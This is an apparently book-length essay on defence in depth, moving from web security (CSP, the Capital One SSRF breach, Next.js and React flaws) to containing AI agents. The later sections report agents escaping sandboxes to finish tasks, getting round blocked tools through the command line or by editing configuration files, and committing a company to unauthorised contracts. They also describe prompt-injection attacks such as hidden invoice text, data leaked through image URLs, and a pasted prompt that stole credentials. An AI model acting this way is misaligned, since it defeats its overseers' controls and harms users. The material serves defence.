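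Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that maintaining a safe list for a complex application was infeasible, and recommended nonces instead. For each page, the application generates an unguessable random value and puts it in the policy and on every script it means to run. The browser runs only scripts with the matching value, so a script injected by an attacker who doesn't know the value won't run. They also proposed an option called "strict-dynamic", which lets a trusted script load others without a list of domains. This makes nonces easier to adopt, but if a trusted script builds a new script from an attacker's text, the browser will run that script too.

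Ten years later, many policies still allow inline scripts. Report URI (2026), a company that sells CSP monitoring, examined 170,057 policies in June 2026 and found that 46.8% had the setting that allows inline scripts, 24.7% had nonces and 1.6% had "strict-dynamic". The 46.8% overstates the problem, because up-to-date browsers ignore the setting if the policy also has a nonce, and some developers include both to support old browsers. Even so, at least 22.1% of all policies (46.8% minus 24.7%) had the setting without a nonce. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 2016 study, which also tested the lists of domains.

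The same company offers some evidence that CSP works when developers deploy it properly. According to Report URI's *Client-Side Security Reporting*, XSS accounted for 30% of Google's payments to outside bug hunters in 2018 and 4.1% in 2023, as Google moved its products to CSP. But the share would also shrink if Google paid more for other kinds of flaw, or if its developers got better at output encoding.

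### Capital One and the metadata service

In 2019 an attacker copied data on about 106 million people from the cloud storage of Capital One, an American bank. The attacker got in through a firewall running on a server that the bank rented from Amazon. A request from the attacker made this server send a second request to an internal address, and the response contained credentials for the bank's cloud account. The trick with the customer's logo works the same way, except that at Capital One a protective layer forwarded the request.

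The internal address belonged to the instance metadata service. Software on a server in Amazon's cloud can query this service for information about the server, including temporary credentials for whatever role the owner has assigned to it, so developers don't have to store passwords in their programs. Only software on the server can reach the service, and the first version answered any correctly addressed request. This is safe as long as that software makes only the requests the server's owner intends. In an SSRF attack, the request comes from the server, so the network restriction lets it through as designed.

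AWS released a second version of its instance metadata service in November 2019, four months after the Capital One breach, according to InstaTunnel's *Cloud Metadata Service Exploitation* (2025). AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes the new version in unusual detail. AWS does not name Capital One, but the first failure it plans for is a badly configured web application firewall.

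In the new version, software has to begin a session with a PUT request, a type that browsers and websites seldom use. The service replies with a secret token, valid for up to six hours, and the software includes the token in every later request. AWS matched these and two further checks to particular failures of the outer layers:

| Layer assumed to have failed | Why the attacker usually gets no credentials |
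|---|---|
| A WAF that forwards outside requests to internal addresses | Very few such WAFs forward PUT requests |
| A reverse proxy that does the same | Proxies normally add a header with the original sender's address, and the service gives no token to a request with that header |
| An application with an SSRF flaw | The attacker would have to make it send a PUT request and then add the token to later ones |
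| A server wrongly set up to pass on network traffic | The reply with the token may travel only one step, so the server discards it instead of forwarding it |

AWS considered requiring a fixed header on every request but rejected the idea because its analysis found many SSRF flaws that let the attacker set headers. AWS says the session design stops the vast majority of real SSRF flaws but gives no figure. The first three checks rely on how the failed layer usually behaves. They are weaker than a signature that an attacker can't forge, because a proxy that forwards PUT requests and adds no header would still get a token.

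The second version of the metadata service defends against a bypass but offers little protection against a compromise, because an attacker who can run programs on the server can send a PUT request as easily as the legitimate software can. The damage then depends on what the server's role permits. A firewall has no obvious need to read customers' records, but the attacker in this case used the firewall's credentials to copy them. A role without access to those records would have protected them even with the old metadata service.

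At launch, AWS left both versions on by default and called the old one "fully secure". An attacker could therefore avoid the new checks by using the old version, unless the customer had turned it off. AWS let customers count requests to the old version so that they would know when they could safely turn it off. It also marked each set of credentials with the version that had issued it, so that a storage service could refuse credentials from the old one. Datadog Security Labs later described adoption of the new version as unfortunately slow.

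### The login check that Next.js skipped

Next.js is a widely used framework for building web applications. It lets developers write middleware, code that runs on a request before the routing code chooses a page. Many developers used middleware to check for a login cookie and turn away anyone without one. In March 2025 the maintainers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-29927, that let an outsider skip the middleware.

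Vercel, the company that maintains Next.js, explains the cause in *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025). Middleware sometimes requests a page from its own application, which could trigger the middleware again and create an endless loop. To prevent this, Next.js added an internal header to such requests indicating that the middleware had already run. But it also accepted the header from outsiders, so anyone who included it in a request could bypass the login check. An application that trusts a login proxy's identity header has the same weakness.

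If the accounting service had checked logins only in middleware, and its handler had looked up any invoice number it received, the attacker could have read invoice 1043 without an account. With an ownership check in the data query, the same request would have returned nothing, because without a valid session there is no customer number to put in the query.

The maintainers made the same distinction in Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025), which says the flaw affected self-hosted applications that relied on middleware for security checks and did not repeat those checks later. Applications exported as static pages were safe because they never run middleware. Applications hosted by Vercel or Netlify were also safe because a separate system does the routing there. Vercel calls its own platform "incidentally invulnerable" because nobody had separated the routing to protect against this kind of flaw.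 Vercel later admitted that its first announcement, which was based on an old template, had confused people about what had protected them by mentioning the company's firewall.

The maintainers advised users to update or, if they couldn't, to block outside requests containing the internal header before they reached the application. Customers of the network company Cloudflare could block them by turning on a WAF rule. The updated framework checks the header and removes it if the check fails. In the post-mortem, Vercel also recommends against using middleware as the only protection for a page. It accepts an early check in middleware as a convenience, for instance to send logged-in users straight to their accounts.

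An application may also have to rely on its inner check for weeks before a patch is available. Two researchers reported the flaw on February 27. Because they had first found it in old versions, Vercel gave it low priority, and the framework's team confirmed it only on March 14. The main patches came out on March 17 and 18. Until then, the framework's users had no patch and no warning, but an application that repeated its login check was safe from the flaw.

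### Do WAFs buy time or excuse bad code?

Security specialists have long disagreed about WAFs. The cloud consultancy DoiT argues that managers add a WAF as a stopgap and plan to fix the application later, but the team becomes complacent and the code gets less and less secure. Sagan described the same shirking among guards. Defenders answer that a filter can go live within hours, while installing a patch everywhere takes much longer.

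A flaw in React (CVE-2025-55182), the library that Next.js is built on, tested both arguments in December 2025. The flaw was in code that decodes requests to the server, and the React team (2025) gave it the highest possible severity score. Anyone on the internet could run code on the server by sending one crafted request, without logging in. In the accounting service, the attacker would take over the application before the handler had checked anything. A login check or a parameterised query is useless if the attacker controls the program that contains it. Only the layers designed for a compromised server would still help, such as the narrow database account, the egress control and the limited cloud role.

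The complaint about bad code applies less here, because the accounting service could have been vulnerable even if its own developers had written flawless code. The researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on November 29, and the React team released the fix on December 3. Between those dates, the React team and Vercel told hosting and security companies in confidence, so that filters were ready when the flaw became public. Davidson credits this coordination with "a meaningful security benefit" from the moment of publication on his page about the flaw, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)*.

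Attacks soon followed. CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel's sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell* reports that by mid-December one security firm had confirmed more than 60 affected organisations, and another had counted nearly 200 working public exploits. Vercel, which runs a WAF in front of its customers' applications, says in *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* that it blocked more than six million attempts on vulnerable applications within weeks. One person with a script can make thousands of attempts on the same site, so this figure doesn't show how many break-ins Vercel prevented.

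Vercel also paid researchers $50,000 for each new way past its WAF. The 116 participants reported 20 distinct bypasses, most of them within the first day. Vercel's engineers turned each one into a permanent test and could eventually update the rules in about half an hour. The results support both sides. The filter had at least 20 holes when the contest began, any of which would have been enough for an attacker, but Vercel closed them quickly, while many customers had yet to patch.

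The best evidence comes from a second layer that Vercel built in case the WAF failed. It runs inside the application and stops React from turning text in a request into running code, the step the attack depends on. Many of the bypasses worked by disguising the attack, since the WAF has to recognise it by its appearance, but a disguise doesn't help against the inner layer because it blocks the action itself. Littlewood and Strigini would call this tailored diversity. Each time the inner layer stops something, it alerts the security team that an attack has got past the WAF. Vercel says these alerts give it high confidence that the WAF was very effective. That is better evidence than a count of blocked requests, though Vercel is judging its own product, doesn't say how many alerts there were, and had the inner layer on only 96% of its traffic.

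Nobody involved presented the filters as a substitute for the patch. The React team told users not to depend on them, and Vercel told customers in its *Summary of CVE-2025-55182* not to rely on the WAF for full protection. It also put warnings on customers' dashboards and offered a tool that installs the patch. These measures address DoiT's complaint, because a team that sees a warning every day has less excuse to forget that it is still vulnerable. Neither side gives figures that would settle whether teams with a WAF patch more slowly.

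Even DoiT accepts that a WAF may be the only protection available for an application that its owner bought and cannot fix. Even a capable team also has little else to use in the days before a patch. The argument for a permanent WAF in place of secure code is much weaker, because no rule against attack patterns will stop the request for invoice 1043.

A hurried change to a WAF can also do damage. Cloudflare (2025) found that its filter examined only the first 128 kilobytes of a request, while Next.js by default accepts up to a megabyte. On December 5 it began raising the limit gradually. An internal testing tool did not support the larger size, so engineers switched it off with a system that applies changes to every server within seconds. This triggered an old bug in part of the network and, although no attacker was involved, websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned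 errors for 25 minutes.

Cloudflare had already suffered a similar but longer outage in November, and part of its remedy is to make more of its systems fail open. If a settings file is corrupt, the software will return to a known good state or let traffic through without scoring it for risk. Some customers may get to choose between failing open and blocking traffic. Failing open makes sense for a company whose customers mostly want their websites to stay up, but when these systems fail, requests may reach the accounting service with less filtering than its developers expect, or none.

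## AI agents built for a compromised model, 2022 to 2026

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as answering email or fixing code. The model only takes in text and produces more text. Ordinary software around it, called a harness, connects it to tools (such as a mailbox search or a payment system), the credentials those tools need, a memory that keeps notes between sessions, and usually a network. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, describes the usual mechanism in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). To search the mailbox, the model writes a line in an agreed format containing the search terms. The harness scans the model's output for such lines, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input.

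The model receives those results and the user's request as a single stream of text. If one of the emails contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had written it. Willison named this attack prompt injection in 2022, after SQL injection, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and values apart, but language models have no equivalent. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow instructions in one part of its input and treat the rest only as data.

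Applied strictly, defence in depth means building each layer as if the one in front of it had failed, so whoever designs the systems around an AI model should assume that an attacker controls the model. Once the model has read an outsider's text, the outsider may in effect have written any of its later output, including requests to tools, replies to the user and notes for its own memory.

### One invoice, from email to payment

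OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an AI agent would handle paying the invoices a company receives by email. Conventional software stops when an invoice doesn't fit its rules, and an employee who notices something odd can ask a colleague. An agent is useful because it can interpret an unusual invoice and find a way to finish the job, but it may also take steps that nobody foresaw. In OpenAI's example, which involves no attacker, the agent finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can go on processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

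Suppose an attacker emails an invoice that looks like one from the company's paper supplier. In white text on a white background, the attacker writes that the supplier has changed banks, gives a new account number and asks for copies of the last three months' invoices.

The harness can label the email as coming from an untrusted outsider before the model reads it. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, found that such labels can have a large effect. Han attacked three agent programs through a channel that lets one agent send tasks to another. One program, Hermes, added a warning that the sender was untrusted, and with one model and attack, all 20 attempts failed. When Han replaced the warning with neutral wording, 12 of 20 succeeded. In a related test, a warning on text from a malicious tool cut the attacker's successes from 19 in 20 to none. Han chose the combination of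 model and attack on which the three programs differed most, so the effect is probably smaller elsewhere.

Developers also train models to ignore instructions in this kind of text. The training can't rely on the label, because hostile text may arrive by a route nobody thought to label. The agents in Han's study didn't label text from tools or stored memories.

The next layer is a classifier, often a smaller language model, that looks for injected instructions. Its designer should assume that the main model will obey whatever it reads, so the classifier has to inspect the email first. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recommends inspecting the results of network tools before the model reads them. After a successful injection, the log may show only an authorised request. But the classifier also reads the attacker's text, and language models tend to make the same mistakes,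 so an injection that fools the main model may fool the classifier too. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a different weakness, in a filter meant to keep a furniture shop's chatbot on topic. The filter gives one verdict per message, so it may let a forbidden question through if the same message also asks about furniture.

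Suppose the classifier also misses the hidden text, and the model requests a payment to the new account. A policy check, written in ordinary code, compares the request with the company's rules. The check can't treat a request as legitimate because the classifier flagged nothing, and it shouldn't rely on the model for the facts it needs. It looks up the supplier's account number in the company's own records, finds that it doesn't match the one in the request, and blocks the payment. OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls like this from advisory checks, such as a second model that recommends asking a person, and says advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

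The model may also find a way around the policy check, for example by writing a program that contacts the bank directly. The credentials should be safe even if some requests never pass through the check. A separate service can hold the main bank credential, so that it never enters the model's text or the sandbox, and issue a short-lived one that works only for this task. The payment system should enforce the list of payees and the spending limit again, since OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The company also needs a separate way to revoke credentials, because another service may still hold a working one after the agent is stopped.

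The sandbox's designer assumes that the attacker has got the model to run a program the attacker chose. The sandbox lets that program reach the invoice folder but not the payroll files or the rest of the company's machines. OpenAI warns that a harness doesn't necessarily provide this isolation, so the company has to check that something else does.

The agent needs the old invoices for its work, so the sandbox can't hide them. The egress control, which limits where the data can go, has to be built as if an attacker's program had already read them. It also has to cover what the agent shows the user. Willison describes an injection that makes the model put private data into the web address of an image. When the image loads on the user's screen, the data goes to the attacker without a click. The company can allow images and links only from approved sites, but the agent also has to send email,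 so the company needs a rule about who may receive a reply.

Finally, a person approves the payment, but they can't rely on the model's summary of the invoice, because the attacker may have dictated it. The approval screen should show the account number from the payment request next to the one in the supplier's record. The reply to the supplier is harder to check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker can have the model hide stolen data in characters that don't show on a screen, so even a careful reader could miss it. People who approve many requests also tend to stop reading them.

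### Sub-agents and memory

Larger agents often divide their work among sub-agents, each running a model with its own instructions. The invoice agent could hand the email to a sub-agent and ask for the supplier's name, the amount and the due date. This can contain the attack if the sub-agent has no tools and the harness accepts only a name, a number and a date.

The attacker may still have written those three values. Anthropic warns against designs that trust a sub-agent's report more than a raw tool result because the report came from "us". In 2023 Willison similarly warned that one model's output can carry an injection into another model. A report therefore deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text the sub-agent read, and the payment needs the same checks as before. If the main agent passes the report to another sub-agent, it should keep the label identifying an outsider's email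 as the source.

Memory creates the same problem over a longer period. If the model saves a note that the paper supplier has a new bank account, the harness may load that note in every later session, long after anyone last looked at the email. Han tested this by copying the memory of a successful attack into an agent that had resisted the same attack every time. The attacker then succeeded in seven of 20 runs. Adding a warning label to the stored memories reduced the number of successful attacks to zero.

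### The dual-model pattern

All the layers so far surround a model that both reads hostile text and uses tools. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting these jobs between two models. The privileged model takes the user's requests and has the tools, but it never sees text from outsiders. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, and the designer expects it to start following an attacker's instructions at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

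Willison's own example is an email summary. Applied to the invoice, the pattern works like this:

1. The user asks the agent to pay the latest invoice, and the controller passes this request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for the amount and the account number in $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the two answers as $VAR2 and $VAR3.
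4. The privileged model asks to pay $VAR2 to $VAR3. The controller fills in the real values and makes the payment.

The privileged model never reads the hidden request for old invoices, so the request can't make it send them. Willison allows one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed list, such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", the controller can check that the answer is on the list and then show it to the privileged model. The monitor in OpenSSH protects itself similarly by accepting only a few kinds of request from the process that handles connections from unauthenticated users.

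Willison called the solution "pretty bad" in the article that proposed it. It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets outside text reach the privileged model makes the extra work useless. The pattern doesn't protect a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request, and the quarantined model's output can still mislead the user. For example, a hostile summary might tell the user to copy a block of scrambled text into a certain website to see a funny picture, when the text is really the user's private data.

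The fourth step also has a flaw that Willison had not noticed. The attacker can't change the plan but can still choose the account number.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper introducing CaMeL, a system that builds on Willison's pattern, describes this flaw. In its example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document that he requested in a meeting. The quarantined model looks up Bob's email address in the meeting notes, where a hidden instruction can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows its plan correctly but sends the document to the attacker.

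CaMeL keeps track of where each value came from. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, before it has seen any outside text. For the invoice, the program might be:

```
email = get_latest_invoice()
amount = quarantined_model("Find the amount due", email)
account = quarantined_model("Find the account number", email)
pay(account, amount)
```

A purpose-built interpreter runs the program one step at a time and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record each value's source and who may read it. Anything derived from the email inherits the email's tags, which show that an outsider may have chosen both the amount and the account. Before running the last line, the interpreter applies a policy, such as allowing payments only to accounts in the supplier records. If the account isn't there, it blocks the payment or requires a person's approval. The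 policy is ordinary code, so instructions in the email can't override it. CaMeL's capabilities control what may happen to a piece of data, unlike those Schroeder used in 1972 to list what a program could do to each object.

The policy has to cover every value that matters. If it checks only the account, a dishonest supplier could still inflate the amount, so the company would also need a rule that compares the amount with the purchase order.

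CaMeL's main drawback is that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and cases the policies don't settle go to the user for approval. Willison is enthusiastic about the design but nervous about this part, because he has worked on application security for two decades and still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system. The DeepMind researchers say they have not fully solved prompt injection.

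The separation also benefits privacy. Finding an account number in an email is easier than planning a task, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the larger, privileged model would then never see the email.

### Six patterns and what they cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the general principle behind such designs as follows. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on current language models, so they ask which more limited agents would still be useful. They describe six patterns, including Willison's and a general form of CaMeL's.

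| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Outside data never reaches the model, but a hostile request can still pick a listed action | Any request that the developers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change what a planned email says or whom a planned payment goes to | Changing the plan in response to what it finds |
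| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document put in the wrong group | Tasks that don't divide into separate documents |
| Dual model | One model reads and another acts | Change the values and text that the reading model returns | Plans that depend on reading the text |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before it reads outside text | Change values, unless a policy stops them | Unplanned steps, and the time spent on policies |
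| Context minimisation | The harness deletes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Affect the choice of the first action | Replies that depend on how the user put the question |

The map-reduce pattern suits an agent that collects the month's invoices from a folder and emails them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files, instructions in a single hostile file can make it send other documents to the attacker. Under map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. The attacker can then at most get the hostile file included in the email, which they could also do by supplying a real invoice.

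How much usefulness an agent loses by following a fixed plan depends on its job. An email assistant loses little, because it seldom has a good reason to change its next step in response to a stranger's message. An agent that answers business questions from a database loses more, because it can no longer use the first results to decide whether to run another query.

A fixed plan can also leave room for attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that has committed to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Malicious instructions in a file could still make it find confidential documents and move them to a public network drive. For the email assistant, they consider a case where the quarantined model drafts a reply and the privileged model sends it without reading it. The reply goes to the right colleague, but the attacker may have added instructions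 for that colleague or another injection aimed at the colleague's own assistant.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test that a developer can apply without redesigning the agent. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
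- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should run only if a person approves its actions or another reliable check takes that person's place.

In a typical theft, a spam email contains instructions for an assistant to collect the user's private messages and forward them to the attacker. The rule is meant to break this chain, and Meta lists three ways to do it. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to anything private, or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft.

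Each option takes away something users want. Meta's imaginary travel assistant needs both the web and the user's personal details, so a person has to confirm every booking, and the assistant can't visit web addresses it composed itself. A research assistant can browse freely and fill in forms, but only in a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. A coding agent can change a company's internal systems without asking, as long as a filter first removes anything written by untrusted authors from what it reads. The filter sometimes blocks harmless material, which a person then has to release.

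The invoice agent has all three properties, so under the rule a person has to approve its payments. The company could instead accept invoices only from registered suppliers, but this fails if an attacker breaks into a supplier's mailbox. Meta also allows an agent to move between permitted combinations during a session. For example, it might search the web and then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens any internal records. It can't regain those connections because the web pages are still in the model's context.

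The rule is easy to remember but rather coarse. It treats an agent that can read one invoice the same as one that can read the whole mailbox, so Meta says it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it. It also doesn't cover injections that only falsify an answer, which Meta classes as less serious. But a false answer from the invoice agent could persuade someone to approve the payment.

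### How often injections succeed

Defences that looked strong in their developers' own tests have done badly against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them with a success rate above 90%, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

Models have since become much harder to attack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt and 63% of the time within 100 attempts. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports success rates of about 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. Gray Swan has more than one benchmark, and these figures may not come from the same one, so the size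 of the improvement is uncertain.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 4.7 this gives 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%. The same calculation works for the other models with published figures for one attempt and for several:

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts, measured | Several attempts, if independent |
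|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% within 100 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 37.6% |

The measured rate is lower in every case, probably because some test tasks are much easier to attack than others, so a task that has resisted several attempts is likely to resist the next. An attacker who learns from each failure raises the rate, but evidently not by enough to cancel this effect. This only partly helps a company, because a real attacker can choose the easy tasks. Even for Opus 4.7, repeated attempts multiplied the attacker's chances by at least 50.

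Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did better still. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces results in which attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 43.9% of the time against the weakest version of GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios in which it operated a web browser, though that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

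An agent's resistance to attack depends heavily on what it is doing, so a single figure for its model is of little use in judging it. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attacks was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

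All these figures measure whether an attack succeeds, but they don't show which layer stopped the others. Han recorded everything that passed between the agent program and the model in order to find out. Across 900 attacks, on three agent programs paired with five models, this is what happened:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused, or did only the harmless part | 451 | 50.1% |
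| The model began and then stopped by itself | 124 | 13.8% |
| The model complied, and the agent program blocked the action | 82 | 9.1% |
| The attacker obtained sensitive information | 243 | 27.0% |

In 325 cases the model complied, leaving only the agent program's own controls, which stopped 82 of the attacks, about a quarter. Han designed the attacks to produce a range of outcomes, so this rate is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

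The raw records show that the inner layer did so badly because the model often found another way to attempt what a control had blocked. A control on one tool is of little use if another tool can produce the same effect. When Hermes stopped its file tool from writing to a protected location, the model wrote there through the command line. When OpenClaw, another of the three programs, blocked a command, the model edited the configuration file directly.

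In one configuration, however, the inner layer held in all 20 runs. OpenClaw was running the model Kimi K2.7 Code, and the attack was disguised as a request to repair a script. The model complied at least partly in every run, but the attacker never reached their goal. With the same model and attack, the attacker succeeded in seven of 20 runs on Hermes and in all 20 on Claude Code. The samples are small, but the differences are too large to be chance. They show that the software around a model can protect a company even when the model's judgement fails every time.

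### Detectors or fixed limits

Willison thinks that adding more AI to detect attacks is the wrong approach. If a filter catches 99% of known injections, attackers will look for the other 1%, and nobody would accept a defence against SQL injection that failed so often. As he puts it, "In application security 99% is a failing grade". Even the 0.1% attack success rate for Opus 4.7 matters when attacks are easy to repeat. If an attacker sent one hostile invoice to each of 10,000 companies and succeeded at that rate, about ten would pay. On this view, a layer counts only if it holds however persuasive the attacker's text is, as a payee list in the payment system or an interpreter like CaMeL's does.

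Other specialists value detectors because they make attacks harder. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who don't rely on detectors for guarantees, agree that an attacker has to deceive both systems. Schneier accepts that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but thinks defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. An attacker who needs 100 attempts gives the company up to 99 chances to notice and block the sender. This advantage shrinks if the attacker can rent the same model and practise in private, though the attacker may still not know the company's own classifier and instructions.

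Detectors can also catch harm that is difficult to define in a rule. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, and a hostile calendar entry rewrites the message to ask the boss to approve a payment. A limit on recipients would not block the email, because it goes to the right person by the planned route and contains information the boss may see, but a classifier might flag the payment request. Anthropic puts most of its engineering effort into limits around the model, but still wants the defences to overlap because in some places no such limit is available.

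Fixed limits can fail when they cover only one of several routes, as Han's results show. Strict limits also get in the way of legitimate work, and OpenAI warns that this can drive employees to tools with fewer controls.

The fixed limits matter most where a mistake would be large or impossible to undo. Suppose the payment system limits the invoice agent to paying $1,000 a day to accounts that aren't in the supplier records. If the detectors miss everything, the company can lose $1,000 a day this way until somebody notices. If they catch 99 of every 100 hostile invoices, it will lose nothing on most days. Without the limit, a single missed invoice could cost the company everything in the account.

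## Containment failures in agent systems, 2025 and 2026

Companies that run AI agents keep finding that agents can cause harm in ways their fixed limits don't cover. In May 2026, Anthropic described several such cases in its own products. The company now routinely gives its Claude models enough access to bring down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It argues that better training makes a failure less likely, but wider access increases the damage a failure could do. Its engineers therefore try to limit that damage.

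Engineers who apply defence in depth to agent systems assume that the model will sometimes do harm. An attacker may use prompt injection, the user may ask for something dangerous, or the model may find its own way round a restriction. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape from a sandbox just to finish a task.

### Three designs

The chat service claude.ai runs the programs it writes on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session. The container uses gVisor, software that handles most of a program's requests to the operating system so that few reach the server's own kernel. If an attacker takes over the model, the programs it writes can't reach the user's computer, because they don't run there. If the container fails too, the attacker still has to get from that server into the rest of Anthropic's systems. The drawback is that the agent can't work directly with files on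 the user's computer.

Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the developer's computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network, so the developer was the layer behind the model. Anthropic later added a sandbox designed for cases where both the model and the developer fail. Inside it, the agent can read widely, but it can change files only in the project folder and has no network access by default. A process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to apply these limits. A persuasive prompt injection or a careless approval can let a command run without them, so the sandbox partly depends on the layers in front of it.

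Claude Cowork does general office work for people who may not be able to judge a technical command. Its programs run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. They can access only the folders the user has chosen, and the user's passwords and keys stay outside the virtual machine. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms, two of which work from outside the virtual machine. Those two should hold even if an attacker gains full control inside it, though the attacker could still damage the chosen folders.

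In the first version of Cowork, the agent's harness also ran inside the virtual machine, and no process outside it could grant exceptions. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the harness out of the virtual machine and onto the user's computer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* also attributes the change to reliability.

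Anthropic says the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still restricts any code the agent runs. That seems right for the code, but a flaw in the harness could now do more damage. Anthropic also moved the local connectors, programs that link the agent to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. It treats them like anything else a user might install, so the virtual machine no longer limits what a malicious connector can do.

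### Approval fatigue

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, and this approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch.

Most of the requests behind the 93% approval rate may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. A better test would plant harmful requests and count how many of them people approve. Experienced users approved automatically about twice as often as new ones, but they also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble instead, and trouble gets harder to spot as the agent's commands become more complicated.

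The sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. That figure measures convenience rather than safety, since removing the requests altogether would have cut them by 100%. The safety comes from the sandbox's limits, which made most of the requests unnecessary.

Anthropic has built an "auto mode", in which a classifier approves or blocks commands in place of the user. The classifier blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond the agent's task, so Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

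### Four false assumptions

Claude Code asks whether the user trusts a project folder before it starts work there. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let an attacker's code run before the user answered. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded someone else's project to review it. Claude Code read the project's settings file as it started, and the file could contain a command to run immediately. Anthropic had treated the settings as harmless because they were on the user's computer. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads them, and Anthropic advises other developers to treat local project files like requests from the internet.

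In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether an attack could come through the user by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, as a colleague asking for help might. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's defences in the model are meant to catch actions the user didn't intend, but here the user had supplied the instructions. A limit on file access or network traffic would have worked regardless of who gave them. However, the sandbox's usual rules would have let the agent read the credentials, so only the network block could have stopped the theft.

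Staff then posted the working prompt in the company's internal chat to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Staff added distinctive text to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Cowork allowed connections only to approved internet domains, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The sandbox and the domain check both worked as designed, but nothing checked whose account was receiving the files. The applications that accepted a login token from any AWS customer's load balancer had a similar flaw.

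Anthropic added a filter that allows requests to its servers only if they carry a token issued to the virtual machine sending them. The filter runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. An attacker with full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to disable the filter, and the domain check would still let the files through.

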